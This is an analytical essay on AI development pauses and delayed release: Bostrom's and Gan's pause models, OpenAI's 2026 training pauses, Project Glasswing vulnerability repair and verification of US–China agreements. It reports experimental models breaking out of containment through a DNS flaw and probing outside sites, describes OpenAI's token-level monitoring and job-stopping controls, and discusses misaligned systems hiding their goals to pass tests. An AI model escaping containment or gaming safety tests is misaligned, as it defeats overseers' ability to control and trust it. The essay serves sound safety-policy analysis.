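Bostrom makes the most detailed argument for a late pause. He divides the future into phases according to how fast safety improves. In Phase 1, nobody can yet build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. Safety researchers study weaker systems and develop theories without knowing how AGI will be designed, and Bostrom expects them to make moderate progress.

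Phase 2 starts when AGI is ready to deploy, and safety progress is at first much faster. For some weeks or months (Phase 2a), researchers can examine the actual system, run it under restrictions, and use its abilities in their work. Progress then slows but remains fast for about a year (2b). Once the easier problems are solved, progress falls back to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years (2c) and finally becomes very slow (2d).

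If most of the safety gains come soon after the system exists, that is the time to pause. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is best to speed up Phase 1, the period before the system exists, so that the safety gains start sooner.

Bostrom and Gan disagree about late pauses partly because they make different assumptions about whether a finished system is dangerous before launch. In Bostrom's main model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so researchers can keep studying an unlaunched system without adding to the danger from it. In Gan's model, the system adds to the hazard every month it exists. OpenAI's July breakout makes Bostrom's assumption look too optimistic, at least with companies' current containment. Bostrom also considers that the world may become more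 dangerous once near-AGI systems exist, for instance through new bioweapons or war, and treats this possibility as a reason to keep the pause short.

He also models a pause whose length depends on what researchers find. At the start of Phase 2, the chance that the system would cause a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and a system with risk r fails the test with probability r. The average risk is 40 percent by the first test, and it falls to about 24 percent if the system passes and rises to about 64 percent if it fails. Launching sooner when the system keeps passing and waiting longer when it keeps failing is better than any pause of fixed length.

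Even in the model, the tests can pick out a terrible system but rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They also depend on a dangerous system not knowing how to pass. Haggstrom argues, in a comment on Amodei, that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its goals, and that existing systems show signs of such awareness. If so, a run of passes could come from a safe system or from a dangerous one that recognizes tests, and Bostrom's policy would launch the dangerous one early.

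### Longer lives or lower risk

Bostrom chooses his launch dates to maximize the expected length and quality of life of people who are alive now, which is a different aim from lowering the risk of takeover. With the lifespans he assumes, a launch that has a chance x of killing everyone at once raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. Nobody trying to minimize the risk of catastrophe would launch on those terms.

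Bostrom's later models are more cautious, but discounting still shortens the pause. He usually discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year, so benefits count for less the later they come. In one variation, death rates drop to the post-AGI level as soon as Phase 2 begins, so very few lives are lost by waiting. The best pause becomes longer but "not dramatically so", in part because of the discounting.

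The phases don't depend on this goal. If safety improves fastest just after the system exists, those months are valuable to anyone who wants less risk. But someone who cares only about risk would keep waiting through the slower phases for as long as Binder's rule favoured delay.

Haggstrom objects that this goal neglects future generations and that it counts people's well-being while largely ignoring their preferences. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble. Bostrom never mentions consent, but he does consider people's concern for those they love. He argues that the old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want to hurry for their grandparents',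 so the two roughly cancel out. This argument covers only people who are already alive, and it doesn't answer the objection about consent.

Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom can disown the policy by pointing to the paper's stated limits. Bostrom does write that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and he lists fourteen ways a pause could go wrong. Some of them would reduce the safety knowledge gained from a pause. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have taught them more. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. An exemption for national security could push development into military projects, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment work. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these is.

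### What builds up during a pause

Bostrom also lists overhang as a danger. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI development stands still, developers can advance explosively when the pause ends. That may be riskier than steady progress, and people will have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. AI Futures Project has the same worry about long international agreements, which could leave a great deal of compute unused and might lead to a very fast takeoff if they collapsed. The group has therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

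However, growing compute can also make people safer, as Gan's plan for a year of safety research illustrates. A company that resumes development with four times as much compute can devote nearly all of the increase to safety and still develop at its old pace, but someone has to make it do so. If competing companies use all their compute to catch up, the same chips produce the overhang that Bostrom fears.

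Gan finds that even catching up after a pause can lower the risk a little. If safety research achieves nothing and companies pause for twelve months at the start of takeoff, waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. But the companies then have more compute and move faster through the later, more dangerous levels of capability, which subtracts 0.201. The chance of takeover falls by almost five percentage points. The benefit disappears if the pause begins after month 12.8, because the model that people have to live with during the pause is already too dangerous. It could also disappear if doubling the speed more than doubles the step hazard, as people who worry about overhang expect.

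Algorithmic improvements, like chips, can build up during a pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A pause that stops large training runs but lets researchers keep improving algorithms could therefore end in a sudden jump in capabilities, even without new chips. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test ideas. Limiting compute for capability experiments should therefore slow the build-up of algorithmic improvements, but limiting only the size of training runs may not.

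### How scientists and developers have used pauses

No AI developer has yet paused for long enough to test these arguments, but biology has a longer precedent. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might spread among people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with rules requiring stronger containment for experiments expected to be more dangerous. The rules called for riskier work to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

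In those seven months, biologists found a safer way to do the experiments but gained little evidence about how dangerous the experiments were. That evidence came later, and US authorities relaxed the rules as laboratories did the work under containment without the harms people had feared.

The second precedent lasted longer but produced less that laboratories could use. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding new "gain-of-function" studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. Over the next three years, a federal advisory board debated the risks and benefits of this research, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a long assessment of them. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky proposals before funding them. Most of the effort went into deciding who should approve such experiments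 and on what grounds, rather than making them safer.

The biologists of 1975 also had safety measures that carried over more easily to later work. A strain of bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory was still too weak ten years later, but a sealed computer system that contains one AI model may not contain the next.

OpenAI's 2026 pauses were much shorter and had narrower aims. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, for the newest models intended for release. The company had just dealt with the July breakout and had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability its own rules class as critical. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's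 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), while the largest planned training runs stayed on hold for longer.

OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run that used tools. The new monitoring checks a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one) and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. It is meant to alert staff within thirty minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much compute as the activity it monitors.

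The restrictions may also have delayed safety research. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until the company could move it to more secure systems, although safety and alignment work had priority.

In September OpenAI again suspended training, resuming eleven days later on 1 October. Experimental models had found a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to reach outside services, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume only with additional safeguards and expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

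Training resumed without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company admits that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

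The pauses produced protection quickly because engineers had specific faults to fix, but the August work had left at least one route to the internet open. The company mostly gained better containment and monitoring, which make current models safer to run but may need rebuilding for stronger ones. Two weeks is too short to learn much about how to train a model that doesn't try to escape, so these pauses are weak evidence about what a year of alignment research would achieve.

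### Measuring safety research

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, as Gan acknowledges. The closest is Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), which measured progress on a single research problem. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, much as people may someday have to train systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can score a method by how much it closes the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in seven days. Nine agents running on Claude then closed 97 percent after five more days, for about $18,000.

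If AI can do safety research this fast, a month of delay may be worth far more than in 2022. But the experiment measured progress on a problem with a clear numerical score, which suits automated trial and error. Researchers have no such score for whether a model is hiding its goals. Closing the gap also doesn't show that the chance of takeover has fallen by any particular amount.

The experiment also included a small test of whether the agents' best method, developed on small models, would transfer to a much larger one. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. One failed attempt doesn't establish that such methods never transfer. But in Gan's scenario, losing half of the early knowledge was enough to double the risk that remained after a pause, and this method seems to have lost more than half of its value when applied to a larger model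 that is already out of date.

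## Delayed release and protection against misuse

The case for delay is easier to make for misuse than for takeover, because defences against misuse can last longer than methods for aligning AI. Alignment methods may stop working when the next model is larger, but once a company has fixed a flaw in its web browser, attackers can't use that flaw however capable their model is. The case for misuse is also narrower, because it concerns one dangerous capability, such as breaking into computers, which developers keep out of general use while the people at risk prepare.

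The argument has four steps, each with its own condition:

- A frontier developer has the capability first. No rival reaches it at the same time, and nobody steals the model.
- Defenders get access. They have to be people who can do something about the weaknesses, which in software usually means whoever maintains the code.
- They repair the weaknesses. This assumes that repair is possible and that enough people have time to do it.
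- The capability spreads only afterwards. The interval has to be long enough for defenders to get access, make repairs and install them.

### How long defenders have

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It runs from when a frontier developer first attains a capability until that capability is widely available. Toner also counts any earlier months when people can clearly see it coming. She thinks the buffer has already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

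The buffer is temporary because matching a fixed level of performance gets much cheaper over time, even as training the best model of the day gets more expensive. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Limits on who can train frontier models may therefore stay enforceable for some time, but a ban on AI that could help a novice attack the power grid gets harder to enforce every year.

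Attackers may not have to wait for costs to fall that far. They need only one well-funded developer to publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run in private. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that such models take around three months on average to match the best closed ones (*Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, October 2025). That estimate is for general ability, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

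In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81 percent on a hacking test, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and that without this the score would have been 90.5 percent. The weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). That was seven months after Anthropic revealed what its unreleased model Claude Mythos could do. The scores don't establish that Kimi matches Mythos, but they suggest that defenders should plan on having only months to prepare before models with similar hacking skills are publicly available.

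A developer can lengthen the buffer by holding back its model, but only until another developer releases an equivalent. Better forecasting also lengthens the buffer by letting defenders start sooner.

### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

The largest test of the argument so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing. Organisations that maintain much of the world's software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The project started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

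Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners quickly found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of these in its most important systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

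It is less clear that Mythos gave defenders a head start. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, but says Mythos is much better at exploiting them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Mythos's lead may well have been more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. If so, holding it back still denied attackers that advantage, but defenders could have begun much of their search without Mythos.

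Repair has gone far more slowly, at least in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Alan Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

| Open-source flaws found with Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
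| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost four years, even with no new reports. The true backlog is smaller, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check and some will be wrong. But Anthropic had another 28,365 candidate flaws that it had not yet reported and no outside firm had reviewed.

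VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, gives an even lower count of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Patrick Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that VulnCheck counts only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. His count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, and seems the better measure of repair. Neither count covers the flaws that partners such as Microsoft find in their own products and patch quietly, so the open-source figures probably make the whole project look worse than it is.

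### Why repair is slow

In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but only 75 of the 530 it had reported by then had patches. The average presumably leaves out the unpatched flaws. People have to reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is, write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Unpaid volunteers do most of this work for JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, according to Ulises Gascón's *Newsletter #017* (2026). The OpenJS Foundation team that handles vulnerability records for many JavaScript projects paused all security operations from 17 September to 6 October so its members could rest. It still published 34 records in September, its highest monthly total.

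More checking before reports go out saves maintainers' time but limits how many they receive. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Anthropic has moved partly toward sending more reports with less checking. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces free scans for projects that want them, after staff and contractors managed to review only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. VulnCheck says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the service did not describe vulnerabilities and rejected them.

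Companies that repair their own code can move much faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November from Anthropic's reports. An extra month of delay probably helps a company with a paid security team more than a volunteer with a backlog of reports. Money and help with repairs may do more for the volunteer than a longer delay.

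A patch also protects only those who install it. It can help attackers target everyone else, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks. The industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, but this gives less protection if an attacker's model can work them out from the patch.

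Repairing a given share of a system's flaws may also reduce the risk of a successful attack by a smaller share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has 1,000 flaws and that an attacker has an independent 1 percent chance of getting in through each. The chance of a successful attack is 1 − 0.99^1000, or almost 100 percent. Repairing 900 flaws still leaves it at 63 percent, and repairing 990 brings it down to about 10 percent. A delay long enough to repair most of the flaws could therefore give that system little protection. Defenders can do better by starting with the flaws that are easiest to exploit.

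### Early access in the United States

Glasswing left one company to decide who counted as a defender. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave the government a part in that decision. It told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

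The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. Either figure can mislead because it covers the government's access, not the time partners have before general release. The order sets no minimum for the partners' period, when software companies, banks and utilities would do most of their repairs.

The order does try to make repair faster. It directs the Treasury and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws, confirms which are real and helps distribute patches. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. These organizations are unlikely to be early partners of an AI company, so this part of the order may matter more than the 30 days.

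Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Nobody has published a count of the repairs made through it, so its effect on misuse is unknown.

In practice the arrangement may not be entirely voluntary. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved each partner. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two top models.

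Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework would exempt open-weight models. That would leave a large gap, because a company can withdraw a closed model if testers missed something, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The exemption makes sense as long as open models have only capabilities that defenders already know from closed models, but it would be a serious mistake if an open model reached a dangerous capability first.

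### Biology has few patches

People can fix a software flaw by rewriting the code, but they can't do the same with the human immune system. If a model reveals how to make a virus more dangerous, early access alerts defenders to the danger without giving them a fix, and a list of the model's findings would itself help attackers.

Vaccines are the nearest equivalent to a patch, but they take much longer. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. Emergencies can shorten this considerably. British and American regulators authorised their first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, but still longer than the few months by which open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier. Defenders also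 have to know which virus to prepare for, and the attacker can choose another.

Fist and colleagues give examples of models that design viral genomes and outperform virologists, which suggests that biological defences are needed soon. A year's delay without preparation only postpones the danger by a year. Delay helps more if people use the time to develop measures that work against many pathogens. Toner, who stresses that she is no expert in the field, suggests broad-spectrum antivirals, a universal flu vaccine, stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring for outbreaks. Factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine would also help, and Amodei adds that faster approval of medicines may strengthen defence against biological attacks.

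Screening DNA orders comes closest to a defense that people can patch. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious customers. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins would probably still work. Many of the designs got past existing screening software. The researchers kept the method confidential while software makers improved their programs, which then caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

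That was a small-scale example of an adaptation buffer, and it worked because a few software makers could repair the weakness for many DNA suppliers at once. The repair doesn't help if an attacker finds a supplier that skips screening, or makes the DNA without a supplier. Two months of warning may be enough to update a screening program, but not to build vaccine factories. How much a delay protects against biological misuse therefore depends mainly on what governments fund before and during it.

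### The offence–defence balance

The offence–defence balance is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic expects AI like Mythos to favour defenders of software eventually, because developers will catch flaws before they release their code. Until then it may favour attackers, who can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write, test and install a repair. A head start for defenders is most useful when, as here, the long-run balance is good but the transition is dangerous. In biology, the balance may favour attackers for much longer.

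There is little evidence on actual attacks. VulnCheck has linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers exploited only two of them, which it considers a reason to doubt that the flaws are as dangerous as Anthropic implied. But a successful head start for defenders would also keep the number low, and attackers may have used unpublished flaws.

Some critics object that delay keeps useful tools from defenders while attackers get them anyway. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that, as models spread, the important question is whether people can harden and monitor the systems they use. Indefinite restriction would also impose heavy burdens. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors and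 military confrontation, even though those weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

The strength of the objection depends on who has to wait. Suppose one developer has a hacking model in January and attackers will get an equivalent open model in September. If the developer keeps its model to itself until September, defenders learn nothing from it and the eight months are mostly wasted. If it gives the model to software maintainers in January and to more defenders over the spring, they get a head start of up to eight months. Holding the model back beyond September mainly hurts defenders, since attackers already have an equivalent.

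The objection therefore holds against a delay that treats attackers and defenders alike, but not against one that gives defenders access first. It still partly applies to Glasswing, because even 200 organisations are a tiny share of those at risk. Anthropic also has a programme that lifts some of the safeguards on its public models for verified security professionals, which is one way to reach more of the organisations at risk without giving everyone the same access.

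### Preparing for capabilities that spread anyway

A better answer to the objection is to make society rely less on keeping the tools scarce. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability, and they urge governments to reform institutions accordingly.

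Glasswing fits this view fairly well. AI made finding flaws much easier, and work then piled up for the people who had to check and fix them. More capable models may reduce some of this work by writing and testing patches, but hospitals and water companies still have to install them. If organisations are the bottleneck, a government that wants to reduce misuse can pay for security staff, replace old equipment and rehearse recovery from attacks, whether or not any developer delays a release.

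*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as the capacity to adapt and treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI capabilities. A hospital, for example, could adapt by keeping offline backups so that a cyberattack doesn't stop treatment for weeks. The backups remain useful even if forecasts of which model would spread, or when, were wrong. They also limit the damage from flaws that defenders never found.

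Delaying release gives people more time to prepare, and preparation makes each month of delay more useful. Fist and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would move resources from the riskiest automated research to resilience, safety research and wider use of existing AI once risk passes a threshold. They want to avoid slowing the spread of existing capabilities and, if possible, to speed it up. This aim is compatible with holding back a few dangerous abilities for a few months, but not with generally keeping frontier models from defenders.

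Society may not build resilience fast enough. Fist and colleagues say that AI's cybersecurity capabilities are doubling every five months, so defenders may still be repairing the weaknesses exposed by one model when the next arrives. Toner concedes that if several new threats came at once, buffers could be too short, and says she doesn't "particularly like our chances" in that case. She also limits her argument to misuse. People have long adapted to criminals getting better tools, but they have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

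## Slowing down while rivals continue

A developer that slows down cannot make anyone else do the same. The most common objection to delay is that someone less careful will take the lead, leaving the world in more danger than if the careful developer had kept going. People make this argument about rival companies, but more often about the United States and China. It rests on four premises:

- A rival is close enough to overtake the leader before the delay has achieved its purpose.
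- The rival keeps advancing at about the same speed when the leader slows down.
- The rival takes less care, so the world is less safe with it in front.
- The rival would refuse to slow down too, or would cheat on an agreement to do so.

If any of these is false, the leader can slow down to some extent without making the world less safe.

### How long a lead lasts

AI Futures Project thinks American AI is about four to eight months ahead of Chinese AI, yet estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, expect an American pause to gain only about six months (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

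Diffusion, the spread of capabilities from the leader to followers, could explain the difference. A follower that trains on the leader's outputs or copies its algorithms has less left to copy as it catches up with a leader that has stopped, so the last part of the gap takes longest to close.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this process. Let G be the gap in capability, a the follower's monthly gain from its own research, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month through diffusion. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month, and the number of months until it closes is

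T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose a follower is six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from diffusion. At its present speed it would cover the gap in six months, so diffusion closes 0.8/6, or about 13 percent, of the gap each month. The ratio δG/a is 80/20 = 4, and the catch-up time T is ln(5)/0.133, or about twelve months. A follower with the same lag that relied only on its own research would take six months.

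Gan assumes, following AI Futures Project, that China would need twelve months, and uses the model to work out how much diffusion that implies. The result is 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, allowing for research speeding up as AI improves. Nobody has measured the real share. If it is much lower, American companies have closer to the six months that Scher and colleagues expect.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through the follower's own research alone. In Gan's scenario, keeping that minimum pace takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute. But a leader that goes this slowly finishes with the follower right behind it and has no time left for a further pause.

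### Whether the rival keeps its speed

Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of AI Futures Project, argues in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if China's progress depends heavily on American models and algorithms, slowing American development slows China too. His group adds that American companies cannot yet protect their systems from a determined foreign government. Racing ahead might therefore give China the most advanced models soon after American companies build them, whereas slowing down while quickly improving security might even lengthen the American lead.

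China might also slow down by choice. AI Futures Project suggests that China could follow American rules because it also wants AI to be safe, but this is more a hope than a forecast. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he may have been wrong to write a scenario in which the United States waits for a deal with China before seriously regulating AI. He now thinks a deal is more likely once the United States has good rules.

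### What a less careful rival adds

Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The scenario is otherwise the same as the eighteen-month takeoff in his earlier work. The table gives the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe.

| What the two countries do | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff, if the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader finishes |
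|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses, for about 12 months, and does safety research | 29% | 49% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 6.7% | 26.1% | 79% |

Although the leader is more careful than the follower, its AI accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk in the eighteen-month race because it reaches dangerous levels of capability first. If only the leader pauses, its AI's contribution falls to 19 points and the follower's is 10. The objection to slowing down therefore fails in this scenario, at least for pauses of up to twelve months, after which the follower overtakes the leader. Halving diffusion would let the leader pause for about fifteen months and would lower the risk from 29 to 18 percent.

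If both countries pause for the same twelve months, the risk is 27 percent, only two percentage points lower than when the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause.

The last column is much less encouraging because it assumes that the follower has to go through its own takeoff. The other two assume that danger ends in both countries once either completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner's AI can defend against the loser's. Under the last column's assumption, a pause by the leader alone achieves little, but it achieves more if the follower also becomes more careful. The 94 percent in that column falls to 62 if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, and to 47 if it keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety advances. This is a good reason to share safety research with rivals.

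These figures are illustrative, since they rest on the same guesses about risk and safety research as Gan's earlier model. The leader's timing also matters in the slower takeoff, where the best time to begin its one-year pause is almost fifteen months in.

### Rules that help at home and hurt abroad

A domestic rule can make the leader's AI safer while making the world less safe. In Gan's eighteen-month scenario, ignoring the follower, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. With the follower racing, the same rule raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. Limiting companies to older models in their research lowers the leader's risk to 68 percent and raises the global risk to 87 percent.

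Both rules slow development most towards the end of takeoff, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up with the leader, and the follower's less careful system adds to the danger. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay more evenly. If the leader spends 5 percent of its compute on capability research and 25 percent on safety, the global risk is 41 percent.

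This result is awkward for AI Futures Project, which considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of its domestic options. The group would loosen the ceiling if China accelerated, while Gan's rule has no such provision. Still, the result shows that regulators can't choose a rule by looking only at the companies they regulate.

### Why agreements have a clock

Even if two countries would both benefit from a pause, each may do better by cheating. Gan gives illustrative values to the four outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both race.

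Now suppose that inspectors have a probability p of detecting cheating early enough for the other country to restart. A country that is caught ends up in a race worth 1.0, so the expected value of cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p. This is less than the 2.5 from complying once p exceeds about 32 percent. Inspections can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain to detect it, although a country that cheats anyway at that level of monitoring still succeeds about two times in three.

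The time available for catching a cheat shrinks during the pause. Neither country advances its AI, but both keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later has the same models but more compute, so it reaches the leader's level sooner. A project started at the beginning of the pause takes twelve months to get there, compared with 8.6 months for one started a year in and 5.7 months for one started two years in, even though the visible gap between the countries never changes.

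Inspectors therefore have to work faster and faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, the time the follower would need to catch up falls below about 6.9 months at month 18.9. From then on, the necessary monitoring costs each country more than it gains from cooperating.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost to both countries |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
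| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs a month to restart after catching a cheat | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries have equal AI and compute, and a twelve-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never starts |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer for both sides, which makes complying more valuable and cheating less tempting, though it does not slow a secret project.

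Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. They also depend on a credible threat to restart. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, which are higher than the example's, a race from the start of the pause is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing. Its threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement is then worth its cost only until month 10.4. People who think a race would almost certainly be fatal may therefore find it harder to deter cheating by threatening to race.

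### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for such an agreement. It is a year-by-year scenario, offered as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, companies would have built it in 2030.

Kokotajlo describes four principles for the deal. It should buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself. Companies should publish their AI research, or "everything but the model weights", as he put it in Axios' *First look*. Access to advanced AI should spread to many companies and countries, so that no small group controls it. And progress should be reversible, so that the world can return to roughly its earlier position if the deal collapses.

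In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped a little with writing the plan, explains how the two governments would enforce it without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Few companies can design or make these chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. The project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

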